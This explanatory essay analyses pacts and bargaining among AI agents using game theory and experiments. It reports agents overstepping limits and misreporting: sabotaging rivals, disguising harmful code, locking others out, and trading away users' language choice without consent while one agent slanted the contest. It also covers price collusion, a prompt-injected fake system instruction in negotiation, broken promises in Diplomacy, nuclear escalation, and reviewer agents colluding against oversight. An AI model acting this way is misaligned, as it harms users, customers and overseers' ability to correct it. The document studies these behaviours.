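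B has to respond to threats against the dummy just as it would to threats against the real files. If it gives in less often, C will go back to threatening the real files. If it gives in more often, it will attract more threats and pay more. C also has to believe that B cares about the dummy, and the owner has to resist telling B to ignore it. A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, since B still pays whenever it would have paid before. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues take the idea from theory to agents built on language models.

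### What a large negotiation competition found

The largest body of evidence on how AI agents bargain comes from ordinary commerce. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025, published in PNAS in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

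A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (firmness and self-interest). Warm agents reached deals significantly more often. When they agreed on a contract, they earned fewer points than cold agents, but they came out ahead overall because fewer of their talks failed. Dominant agents got better terms in their deals but lost part of this advantage through failed talks.

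Extreme aggression did badly. The university's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away, and it struggled to get much for itself. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then pressing for as much value as it could get. Since the participants chose their own instructions, warm agents may also have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully the participants wrote the prompts.

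One agent sent the other side what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, ending with its best and final one, and promised that it wouldn't see the answer. Vaccaro and colleagues report that this agent was among the best at claiming value but left its opponents very dissatisfied. The trick would be dangerous in talks about a pact, because if A used it to learn that B would accept 30, A could demand almost 70.

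Aggressive bargaining can succeed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in trading games. The statistical agents gained the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals.

The benefit of such a strategy depends on what follows a rejection. Suppose B accepts a demand of 68 from A 60% of the time. If refusal leads to a fight worth 50 to A, the demand brings A an average of 60.8, slightly more than the 60 it could get by asking for a fair share. If the fight is worth only 30 to A, the average falls to 52.8.

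If talks over a chair fail, the buyer still has the money and the seller still has the chair, but an agent facing a rival that can delete its files can't get back to safety by walking away. The agent "The Art of the Deal" might have done much better in the competition if its opponents had been afraid to leave. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, says that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. The eagerness to agree that helped warm agents in the competition could also make them easy to extort.

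Each negotiation also stood alone and ended with the deal, so nobody had to decide later whether to keep a promise. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. In the simulation, six countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares, and the software then carries out their agreements within supply limits. An agent using ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 economically, compared with 68.8 for an agent that learned from the results of earlier deals.

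Newer models are probably better negotiators than those in the February 2025 competition. *PieArena* (2026), which uses business-school cases, reports that leading models now perform at the level of MBA students. But skill at dividing a surplus doesn't show what an agent will do when it could take all of it by force. A more relevant test would give the same agents the option to attack during the talks and vary how much damage an attack does.

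## Checking what a pact does to those outside it

A pact can suit both agents that sign it and still harm someone who took no part in the talks. If the Rust and Go agents on the shared server make peace, the TypeScript agent may become easier to attack. A pact between two sellers' agents may raise prices for their customers.

### How a pact can isolate a victim

The economics paper *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker and two possible victims. On the server, the attacker could be the Rust agent, the first victim the TypeScript agent and the bystander the Go agent. Only the Rust agent knows how much it would gain by overpowering each of the others. The other two know how likely each possible gain is, and that the TypeScript agent is the more valuable target. When the Go agent sees the Rust agent attack the TypeScript agent, it has to work out whether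 it will be next.

The Rust agent moves first and decides whether to attack the TypeScript agent, which then surrenders or fights. If it fights, the Go agent sees this and decides whether to join it. If the Go agent joins, the Rust agent faces both at once and the game ends. Otherwise, the Rust agent can then attack the Go agent, which would be alone. Che and colleagues chose this order so that neither victim has to guess whether the other will resist, which leaves uncertainty about the attacker's aims as the only thing that can stop them from fighting together.

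Suppose the Rust agent's two gains are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the larger one comes from the TypeScript agent. The Rust agent loses 0.3 each time it attacks. A victim loses 1 if conquered, plus 0.25 if it fights, whatever the result. The attacker wins with probability 0.8 against one victim and 0.2 against two. A victim that fights alone therefore loses 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 on average, slightly more than the 1 it would lose by surrendering. If the two victims fight together, each loses 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 on average.

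The TypeScript agent will fight only if it expects help, and the Go agent will help only if it thinks its chance of being attacked next is above 0.45. Che and colleagues call this cutoff the bystander's belief threshold. If the TypeScript agent were going to surrender, the Rust agent would attack it whenever the larger gain was above 0.3, which has a probability of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. It would go on to attack the Go agent whenever both gains were above 0.3, with a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. After a first attack, the Go agent's chance of being attacked next is therefore 0.49 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.54.

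That is above the threshold, so the Go agent would help. The Rust agent would then give up 0.6 to fight both victims, with a 0.2 chance of winning at most 2. No attack is worthwhile, so all three agents stay at peace without a pact.

Now suppose the Rust and Go agents sign a non-aggression pact with a penalty of 0.1 for breaking it. Attacking the Go agent now takes 0.4 off the Rust agent's payoff, so the Go agent's risk of being attacked after a first attack falls to 0.6² ÷ 0.91, or about 0.40. Helping to defend the TypeScript agent would break the pact, so it would now take 0.55 off the Go agent's payoff. The Go agent stays out, and the TypeScript agent surrenders. The Rust agent attacks the TypeScript agent with probability 0.91 and the Go agent with probability 0.36. Before the pact, both probabilities were zero.

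The Go agent would have done better not to sign, because the Rust agent would never have started the fight without the pact. The pact can look like protection if the Go agent assumes that the TypeScript agent will fall anyway, since it then reduces the Go agent's chance of being attacked from 0.49 to 0.36. A penalty below about 0.035 would be too small to keep the Go agent out of the fight. A penalty of 0.7 would make the Go agent completely safe, but the TypeScript agent would still face an attack with probability 0.91.

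The result depends on an assumption about what the agents expect. When several equilibria are possible, Che and colleagues assume in their analysis of treaties that the one the attacker prefers will occur. Even with the pact, there is a peaceful equilibrium in which everyone treats any attack as a threat to both victims. The Go agent would then give up 0.55 to avoid losing 1, and the Rust agent would not attack. The pact therefore makes it possible to divide the victims but doesn't guarantee it.

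### Terms that keep the bystander free to help

In the example, letting the Go agent help a victim without breaking the pact isn't a sufficient remedy, because the penalty on the Rust agent already brings the Go agent's risk below the threshold. Having the Rust agent sign the same pact with both victims isn't sufficient either.

| Arrangement | Go's risk after a first attack | Go's loss if it helps | Chance of an attack on TypeScript | Chance of an attack on Go |
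|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust–Go pact | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Rust–Go pact that lets Go help | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Rust signs with both, and they may help each other | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Rust–Go pact that ends if Rust attacks anyone | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The last arrangement works because the Go agent loses its protection when it has to decide whether to help. The pact must end automatically. If the Go agent could choose whether to leave, as Estonia could under its 1932 pact with the Soviet Union, it would stay, because its expected loss would be 0.40 if it stayed and 0.45 if it left to help.

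A collective-defence treaty between the two victims has the opposite effect to a pact with the attacker. It penalises a victim that refuses to help the other, so the Go agent has a reason to help even if it doesn't believe it is in danger. Where the Rust agent has signed with both victims, a penalty of just over 0.02 for refusing to help would be enough to prevent every attack. If the Go agent's pact with the Rust agent forbids it to help, the penalty for abandoning the TypeScript agent has to be more than 0.15, because keeping one promise means breaking the other.

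Collective defence can also draw the Go agent into a quarrel that concerns only the other two. It may encourage the TypeScript agent to provoke such a quarrel or to stage an incident. An agent that promises to defend another therefore needs a way to find out who attacked first.

Raising the penalty for every attack can have the same unwelcome effect as a pact. In the example, raising the penalty for attacking either victim from 0.3 to 0.4 has the same result as the Rust agent signing with both. Che and colleagues explain that an agent that attacks despite a high penalty looks as though it has a special grievance against its first victim, which reassures the bystander. Still higher penalties make attacks rarer again, and a penalty of 1 would end them. An operator that introduces a moderate penalty for aggression should therefore check that the agents are still willing to defend one another.

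The bystander's view of the attack also depends on how similar it is to the victim. If the attacker would gain about as much from attacking either, an attack on one is a strong warning to the other. Copies of the same model doing the same kind of work may therefore find it easier to unite. An attacker can weaken the warning by giving a reason that applies only to its first victim, for example that the TypeScript agent had been using too much memory. Che and colleagues show that such a message can divide the two if it truthfully reveals that the attacker is much more interested in the first. Even a message that reveals nothing may work on a bystander that wants to believe it is safe.

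Protecting the bystander can have a similar effect. In a version with three victims, a promise that the third will later defend the second makes the second less willing to defend the first. On the server, if an operator guarantees the Go agent's files but not the TypeScript agent's, the TypeScript agent could be left without an ally.

### Evidence from pacts among states

Che and colleagues support their model with historical cases instead of statistical tests. They suggest that the German–Soviet pact of August 1939 made Germany's attack on Poland look like a limited conflict rather than a threat to the Soviet Union, which Germany invaded two years later. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. The Soviet Union was also more than a bystander, because it had secretly agreed with Germany on how to divide eastern Europe and invaded Poland itself in September 1939.

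Statistical studies of pacts usually compare pairs of states, which is misleading when a larger group signs a single treaty. Counting a four-state pact as six separate decisions, one for each pair, would exaggerate the evidence. Lupu and Poast (2016), in *Team of former rivals*, instead analysed whole groups. For each group, they measured the density of recently ended rivalries, which is the share of all pairs in the group that had recently stopped being rivals. Groups with higher densities were significantly more likely to form non-aggression pacts.

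This fits their argument that former rivals use pacts to tell outsiders that the danger has passed. That argument gives outsiders a more welcome role than the TypeScript agent in Che and colleagues' model, since a third party that stayed away for fear of a new war may start to trade or cooperate. But the finding is about why groups sign, and it doesn't show that pacts among many states keep the peace or leave outsiders safer.

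Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argues that alliances affect whether a state starts a dispute because the state can learn from them which third parties are likely to intervene. By the same reasoning, an attacker can learn from a public promise of neutrality who is likely to stay out.

Researchers still disagree about whether defensive alliances prevent wars. Leeds and Jesse Johnson argue that they deter attacks, while Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers argue that they provoke them. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to argue that both camps included cases they should have left out. Its reanalysis of their data suggests that alliances deter attacks when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliance, and provoke them only when they don't. AI agents that meet for the first time have no such history, so alliances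 may provoke attacks among them. There is even less evidence from AI agents. Chupilkin found that war became more common when a third agent joined, but his agents could not sign pacts.

### When there may be agents nobody has noticed

The TypeScript agent in the example knows who else is on the server, but an agent on an open network may have found one rival and not know who else is watching. In *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), Dam examines whether such an agent should strike the rival, collaborate with it or do neither. The best-known version of the problem is the Dark Forest argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. Its conclusion is that a civilisation should immediately destroy any other it detects.

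In one of Dam's examples, which lasts three steps, an agent has found a rival that will attack it in the second and third. The agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving a step without an attack, and an attack by the rival has a 0.99 chance of destroying it. If the agent strikes first, it has a 0.9 chance of destroying the rival. The agent cares only about how long it lasts, which Dam measures by the expected number of steps it survives to begin. This number is 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking is better by 0.722 if no other agents are present.

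A hidden agent could reverse this. In the worst case for striking, it destroys the rival itself, then attacks the agent if the agent struck first and protects it if it held back. Striking then leaves the agent up to 0.9 steps worse off. If *w* is the probability that some hidden agent acts, striking is certain to be the better choice on average only if:

(1 − *w*) × 0.722 ≥ *w* × 0.9

This holds for *w* up to about 0.445. The general threshold is *m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)), where *m* is the advantage of the better option when nobody else acts, *a* is the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. In the example, *n* is 2. The threshold falls to 0.398 with six later steps and to 0.039 with two hundred, because a hidden agent has more time to reward or punish.

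Above the threshold, striking may still be right, but that depends on what the agent believes hidden agents would do, which it cannot settle from its knowledge of the rival. Dam's results do not favor any course of action. The threshold is also below one half for collaborating and for doing nothing, so an argument for peace based only on the known rival has the same weakness as an argument for war on that basis.

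The results rest on the strong assumptions that hidden agents may be close enough to respond in the next step and powerful enough to make the agent's death or survival almost certain. If they could attack but never help, the threshold in the first example would rise from 0.445 to 0.471. Slower responses have a larger effect. With six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no hidden agent can respond before the fifth. The results don't apply to an agent that knows every other option would destroy it.

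On a shared server, the simplest answer is to remove the uncertainty about which agents are present. The operator can publish a list of every account and process, and the pact can require every new agent to register before it acts. Agents running under false names would defeat this, so the operator should compile the list from its own records. On an open network, nobody can compile a complete list. There, a possible witness gives an agent a reason to hold back only if the agent thinks witnesses are more likely to punish an attack than to reward it.

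### When restraint becomes collusion

Customers are also outsiders to a pact, and they can lose from an agreement in which nobody attacks anyone. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and buyers choose the cheapest seller. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should keep prices near 10, because rivals can undercut any seller that charges much more.

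The agents with a private channel soon agreed on minimum prices, as described in the first section, and one also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by watching a public listings board and matching one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic doesn't report how many games it ran or which models took part, so the experiment shows that agents can start colluding quickly but not how often they do.

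Such a cartel can hold if its members value future profits enough. Suppose three sellers, each with a unit cost of 10, face 60 buyers who will each pay up to 14. If all three charge 14, each sells 20 units and earns a profit of 80 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 sells all 60 units and earns 239.40 that round. If the others respond by charging 10 for good, nobody earns a profit after that. The threat of this response keeps the cartel stable if the sellers' discount factor is at least about two thirds. With eight sellers, it would need to be at least about seven eighths, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting.

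This is the same permanent retaliation that supports peace in the attack game. Deposits and programs that read each other's code could support a cartel too. But the sellers together gain 240 from 60 customers who each pay 4 more, whereas each agent in the attack game gets 3 instead of 1 because neither does any damage.

It therefore helps to ask who would lose if the agents kept their promise. Agreeing to stay out of each other's directories on a server harms nobody, but agreeing to stay out of each other's niches leaves each group of customers with a single seller. A pact between sellers' agents could forbid them to crash each other's websites or fake each other's orders, while leaving them free to compete on price, quality and customers. Publishing the terms would let customers object if the pact went further.

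Published terms wouldn't reveal the silent version that Anthropic observed, so someone would have to watch the prices. Matching prices prove little, because sellers with the same costs also charge the same when they compete fiercely. Identical prices suggest competition if they are close to 10 and collusion if they are close to 14, so an investigator would need to know the sellers' costs. The investigator could learn more by introducing a new seller to see whether the others cut their prices.

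Agents can also collude against the people they work for. Suppose one agent writes code and another has to reject it if it is unsafe. If they promise not to damage each other's work, the reviewer may stop rejecting anything. A promise not to disable each other could stop a security agent from shutting down an agent that has gone wrong. A pact should therefore define aggression to exclude authorized inspections, rejections and shutdowns.

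### What an agent may promise for its principal

An agent that makes a pact may give away something that belongs to its principal. In several of Anthropic's server runs, Mythos 5 agents ended their fight with a performance contest, and the losers gave up their users' choice of language. Nobody had asked the users whether they accepted the contest. One agent had also privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

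An agent can make some promises without special permission. A user who asks for a program in TypeScript hasn't authorised the agent to destroy other people's files, so a promise to leave those files alone gives up nothing the user was entitled to. Other promises give up more of what the user is entitled to.

| What the TypeScript agent promises | What its user gives up | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
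| Not to delete the Go agent's files | Nothing the user had a right to | The agent |
| To wait an hour while the Go agent runs a test | A little time | The agent, if the deadline allows |
| To hand over some computing time | Resources | The agent, up to a limit set beforehand |
| To let the site run in Go | The result the user asked for | The user |

Instructions rarely spell out these limits. In Anthropic's example, a person who asks an agent to buy new shoes also cares about the size, price and delivery date without mentioning them. Similarly, a user who asks for TypeScript presumably wants the website to keep working, so the agent can reasonably infer that it may hold back from a damaging fight. It is much harder to infer that the agent may hand in a program in another language.

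Principals can set limits in advance, but the limits may rule out every deal. If A's principal set a minimum of 65 in the shared-resource example and B's principal set a minimum of 45, the agents' demands would clash as they did in the previous section, and the agents couldn't settle without exceeding their authority. A principal that sets a high minimum to win concessions, as some may, joins the commitment race itself.

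The Go agent also has reason to ask whether the TypeScript agent has the authority to make a concession. If the TypeScript agent promises to accept a Go program and its user overrules it the next day, the Go agent may already have deleted its backups or handed over computing time in return. Before relying on such a promise, the Go agent should ask to see the instruction that allows it or a confirmation from the user. If neither exists, the agents can still agree to leave each other's files alone and wait for an answer about the rest.

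### When to ask a human

An agent can weigh the delay from asking its principal against the risk of deciding wrongly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the principal would reject the proposed terms, and that accepting them wrongly would do the principal 40 units of harm. Deciding alone then does 4 units of harm on average. If waiting for an answer does only 2, the agent should ask. If the principal is asleep and waiting does 20, asking first looks worse than deciding alone.

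A temporary truce can reduce the harm from waiting. If the agents stop interfering with each other until morning, the delay may cause a loss of 2 instead of 20, and the principal can still make the final decision. When Anthropic's agents did reach a truce, they often did something like this, removing their malicious code and asking for a human to intervene.

The agents also need to ask the right person. If the three agents on the server each report only to their own user, each may get the same instruction again and the fight will resume, so the users have to learn about one another. The operator can stop the fight but may have no right to choose the language. The agents should also send everyone the same account of the dispute, because an agent that slants a contest in its own favour could slant its account too.

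People can receive more requests from agents than they can handle. If 1,000 agents each have one dispute a day and each dispute takes a person ten minutes to settle, an operator needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. Anthropic expects that agents may eventually interact with one another more than people interact with one another or with agents, while today's institutions assume that human-speed oversight is enough. A rule that sends every dispute to a person would then leave agents waiting for hours, or lead tired reviewers to approve whatever they see. Agents can also inspect logs and test proposals faster than a busy user can.

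There are good reasons to let agents settle small disputes, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the result is good. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time. Customers and other bystanders also have no agent in the talks.

An agent that treats its own pact as final may also resist a principal who wants to cancel it. Anthropic warns more generally that giving agents more autonomy has benefits but reduces oversight and corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

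The danger is smaller if the agreements that agents make on their own are temporary and each principal receives a record of what its agent gave away. A principal could then cancel a promise about computing time or the choice of language by giving notice, and the ban on deleting files would stay in force during the notice period. Agents would still have to wait for approval from someone with the authority to give it if they wanted a bargain that was permanent or affected people outside the talks.

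## Testing whether AI agents keep their pacts

An agent may agree to a pact and then break it, so a test has to measure how often agents sign pacts separately from how often they keep them. Suppose one agent signs a pact in every run of an experiment and breaks it in half of them. Another signs in only half of its runs and always keeps the pact, but fights in the other half. Both end half of their runs in peace, but only the second would be a reliable partner.

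| What to measure | What to record on the shared server | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a pact | Whether the agent suggests terms before it does any damage | It may be playing for time |
| Accepting a pact | Whether it agrees to fair terms and refuses bad ones | It may not intend to comply |
| Keeping a pact | Whether it leaves the others' files alone when deleting them would help it | It may not have noticed the opportunity |
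| Noticing a breach | Whether it detects an attack and identifies the attacker | It may accuse everyone |
| Avoiding exploitation | How much it loses to a partner that breaks its word | It may trust nobody and miss good deals |

A test of whether agents keep their word works only if they would gain by breaking it. In the assurance game from the first section, an agent that expects its partner to refrain does best by refraining too, so its restraint is weak evidence that it would honour a promise. In the attack game, such an agent would gain 2 by attacking. A tester could raise that gain step by step and record the level at which the agent first attacks.

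Testers should also run some trials with the same temptation to attack but no pact. If an agent attacks equally often with and without a pact, the pact makes no difference.

An agent that keeps its word in all of 120 trials could still have a true breach rate as high as about 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent with a 2% breach rate has a 64% chance of breaking its word at least once in 50 temptations.

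### Truces on a shared server

The experiment in which agents have to rewrite one program in different languages mainly shows whether they propose and accept peace. In each episode, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). It told each copy to rewrite the same Python program, located on a fourth machine, in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

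Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and became more aggressive as the conflict went on. Some disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four categories. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. Anthropic classed the rest as not settled.

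Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

Anthropic suspects that the difference is partly due to how well the models consider what others are thinking. In successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had behaved badly itself. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating to carry out their own instructions.

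The 98% figure measures eventual agreement, and some of these agreements came after one agent had won. In some episodes, a Mythos agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. An agent that has been locked out has little choice about the terms. Anthropic notes that Mythos-class models are not strictly better at making peace, because they often lock the others out first, and that more capable models can use force sooner. A test should therefore also record how much damage the agents did before the truce and which agent had the advantage when they agreed to it.

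The performance contests that some Mythos 5 agents organised are the experiment's best evidence that agents keep a promise when keeping it is against their interests. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and got nothing, so they still had a reason to fight, as the loser of a lottery over an indivisible stake does. They nevertheless let the Rust agent take over the code. They did worse at avoiding exploitation, since they agreed to a contest that the Rust agent had shaped in its own favour. In its private reasoning, the Rust agent had reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping".

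### What the truces leave open

Anthropic's definition of a truce requires the agents to agree, and Anthropic does not separately report how many truces the agents later broke. Agents that agree to a truce after one hour have three more hours to break it. Checking the activity log for sabotage during that time would be easy.

Even a log with no violations would be weak evidence that the agents keep their promises if they had no reason to break them. Once they have asked a person to choose the language, they may have little to do except wait. In a harder test, the tester would tell one agent, after the truce, that its deadline is in ten minutes and that the other two are offline. If it still left their files alone, that would be much stronger evidence.

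Another limitation is that the agents are all copies of the same model. Copies may reach a truce more easily than models from rival developers would, because they tend to suggest the same boundaries and find the same arguments convincing. They also never meet an agent built to exploit them. A tester with four models to choose from can fill the three places in 20 ways, 16 of which mix models. In some runs, at least one agent should also follow a script to sign a pact and then break it.

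If the 120 runs of this task are independent, Mythos 5's true truce rate on it is probably between 94% and 99.5%. The rate could be very different if the agents were competing for money or if an attack could permanently eliminate a rival.

Two other experiments by Anthropic are relevant to whether agents would notice a breach. In one, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent that this might happen. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the liar lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

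In the other experiment, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had private information, and these pieces together pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. This matters for a pact because only one agent may have seen a breach. If that agent doesn't speak up, or the others stick with what they already believe, the attacker will escape punishment.

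### Early Diplomacy agents

The board game Diplomacy gives players a reason to break their promises. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so a player that takes a centre from a trusting neighbour also becomes stronger.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind let agents agree to restrict their next moves. Agents that could make such agreements beat agents that couldn't, but agents that broke their agreements did better still. This advantage shrank greatly when the others punished offenders by working against them later in the game. As the theory of repeated games would predict, an agent trained against these punishers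 kept nearly all its agreements and broke a few late in the game, when the others could do little in return.

In the same year, Meta presented CICERO, which negotiated with people in ordinary language. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that CICERO combined a language model with planning software and played at a human level, and that later analysis attributed its success mainly to strategy. Meta had designed CICERO to be largely honest, but it could change its plans after making a promise. Peter Park and colleagues documented a game in which CICERO promised to protect England while arranging with Germany to attack it.

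*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), by Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, changed the rules so that players scored points for centres they didn't use to support armies. This rewarded disarming, and there was no single winner. Language models achieved high combined scores, but players designed to exploit them could take advantage of their disarmament. A model that is good at making peace can therefore still be bad at protecting itself from a partner that breaks a pact.

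### How often language models break their promises

Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy without the special training CICERO needed. They tracked promises by four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. The rates varied much more by type of promise than by model.

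| Promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Small | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression or protection | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Support for a move or position | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

The kinds of promise Kimi K2 made only partly explain its high overall rate of broken promises. Nearly half of its promises were to join an attack, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. But if it had made each type of promise in the same proportion as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of its promises.

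Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some understanding of strategic drawbacks and broke the promises that would have limited them most. At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. An agent that orders every unit to stay where it is keeps all its promises not to attack and breaks most of its promises to help. Many smaller models gave such orders more than half the time. The game also rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the software replaced an order with "hold" if retrying failed. Such a mistake can break a promise of support, but it can also prevent an attack that would have broken a non-aggression pact.

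The top row of the table also combines non-aggression pacts with promises of protection. France could break a non-aggression pact only by attacking its partner or helping someone else attack it, but it could break a promise of protection by doing nothing. The rates therefore don't show how often the models attacked a partner they had promised to leave alone.

These rates also don't measure how long a pact would last, because the judge looked only at the next set of orders. If an agent renewed its promise every turn, with the same risk of breaking it each time, about 35% of pacts would survive five turns at Gemini's rate of 18.9%, and only about 3% at Kimi K2's rate of 49.3%.

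Testing an agent against only one kind of opponent can miss problems with how it handles pacts. Kimi K2 broke a promise to a weaker model in one game and trusted a stronger one too much in another. In the first game, Kimi K2 played France and the much smaller Devstral Small played Italy. France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies and promised peace in return. Italy complied fully, but France later invaded. In the second, Kimi K2 played Turkey and gave Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, in return for a ceasefire. Russia took the city and moved against another Turkish centre the next turn.

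There is also weak evidence that negotiating restrained o3. It outscored Kimi K2 by a significant 3.1 points in games without negotiation, but by only 0.65 points in games with negotiation, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to attack its allies, but Kimi K2 may instead have gained more from negotiating.

### Training agents to negotiate

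Better negotiators don't necessarily keep their promises more often. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 Diplomacy games between people. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing planned moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20).

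Li and colleagues then had three language models write replies at 1,000 points in these games. The models' tactics differed from people's but became more similar after training on 18,420 messages that people had sent during periods in which they gained centres. A player can gain a centre by reassuring a neighbour and then attacking it, so this training may teach a model to sound trustworthy without teaching it to keep its word. The models did not continue the games after replying, so the experiment could not show whether this happened.

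In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 by letting it play Diplomacy repeatedly and rewarding its results. It received 1 point for each centre gained, lost 1 for each centre lost, and received 0.02 for each message sent while planning moves. The reward did not depend on whether it kept its promises.

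To find out how the agent's behaviour changed, Yan and colleagues ran its transcripts through another model and looked for patterns that became more or less common during training. The agent appeared to propose formal non-aggression pacts more often, but the evidence for this is mixed. Volunteers read pairs of short excerpts and guessed which came from later in training. When told about the supposed increase in pacts, they guessed correctly only 33% of the time, 15 percentage points less than without any hint.

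The description of these pacts was also loose. In one example, France acknowledged Russia's dominance in the north and said it had no interests in Scandinavia. In another, France proposed a pact of neutrality to Turkey. Neither would count as a non-aggression promise under the coding rule for treaties between states, because France didn't promise to refrain from force. The agent also received a reward for each message and learned to send duplicates to collect it, so a rise in pact proposals could partly reflect a rise in messages of every kind.

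Another possible change was that the agent increasingly proposed peace just before attacking. If so, training to win would produce the kind of agent that a pact has to guard against. But telling the volunteers about this pattern also made their guesses worse, by 23 points. The excerpts were short, so a proposal and the attack that followed might not appear in the same one. A better test would match every pact proposal in the full transcripts to the agent's later orders, then compare the breach rate early and late in training.

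### Crisis simulations

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how models behave when the stakes are much higher than in Diplomacy, where an agent that breaks its word gains a few provinces. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and, at the same time, chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

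These announcements show how well a model's statements predict its actions, although they weren't pacts. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in about 72% to 75% of cases, and Gemini in 50%. Claude's reliability depended heavily on the stakes, so a test limited to minor disputes would have overstated it. When Claude chose a low level of escalation, it had announced that action 84% of the time, but when it chose a middle level, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

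Deadlines had a similar effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost to both rivals. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games against the other models. This fits the theory that promises weaken as the last encounter approaches. Chupilkin's agents also fought more often when they knew when the game would end. But Payne's games with deadlines also involved different crises, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the crisis.

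The results also show that copies of the same model don't always make peace. When Claude Sonnet 4 played against itself, nuclear weapons were first used on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted all 40 turns. Each pairing played only once, so these games are only a reason not to assume that copies will behave as they did on Anthropic's server.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of their choices. Payne finds this alarming. It doesn't show that the models would refuse a pact, though, because the game had no agreement for them to sign and a concession would have benefited only the other side. A simulation with an option for mutual withdrawal would be a better test.

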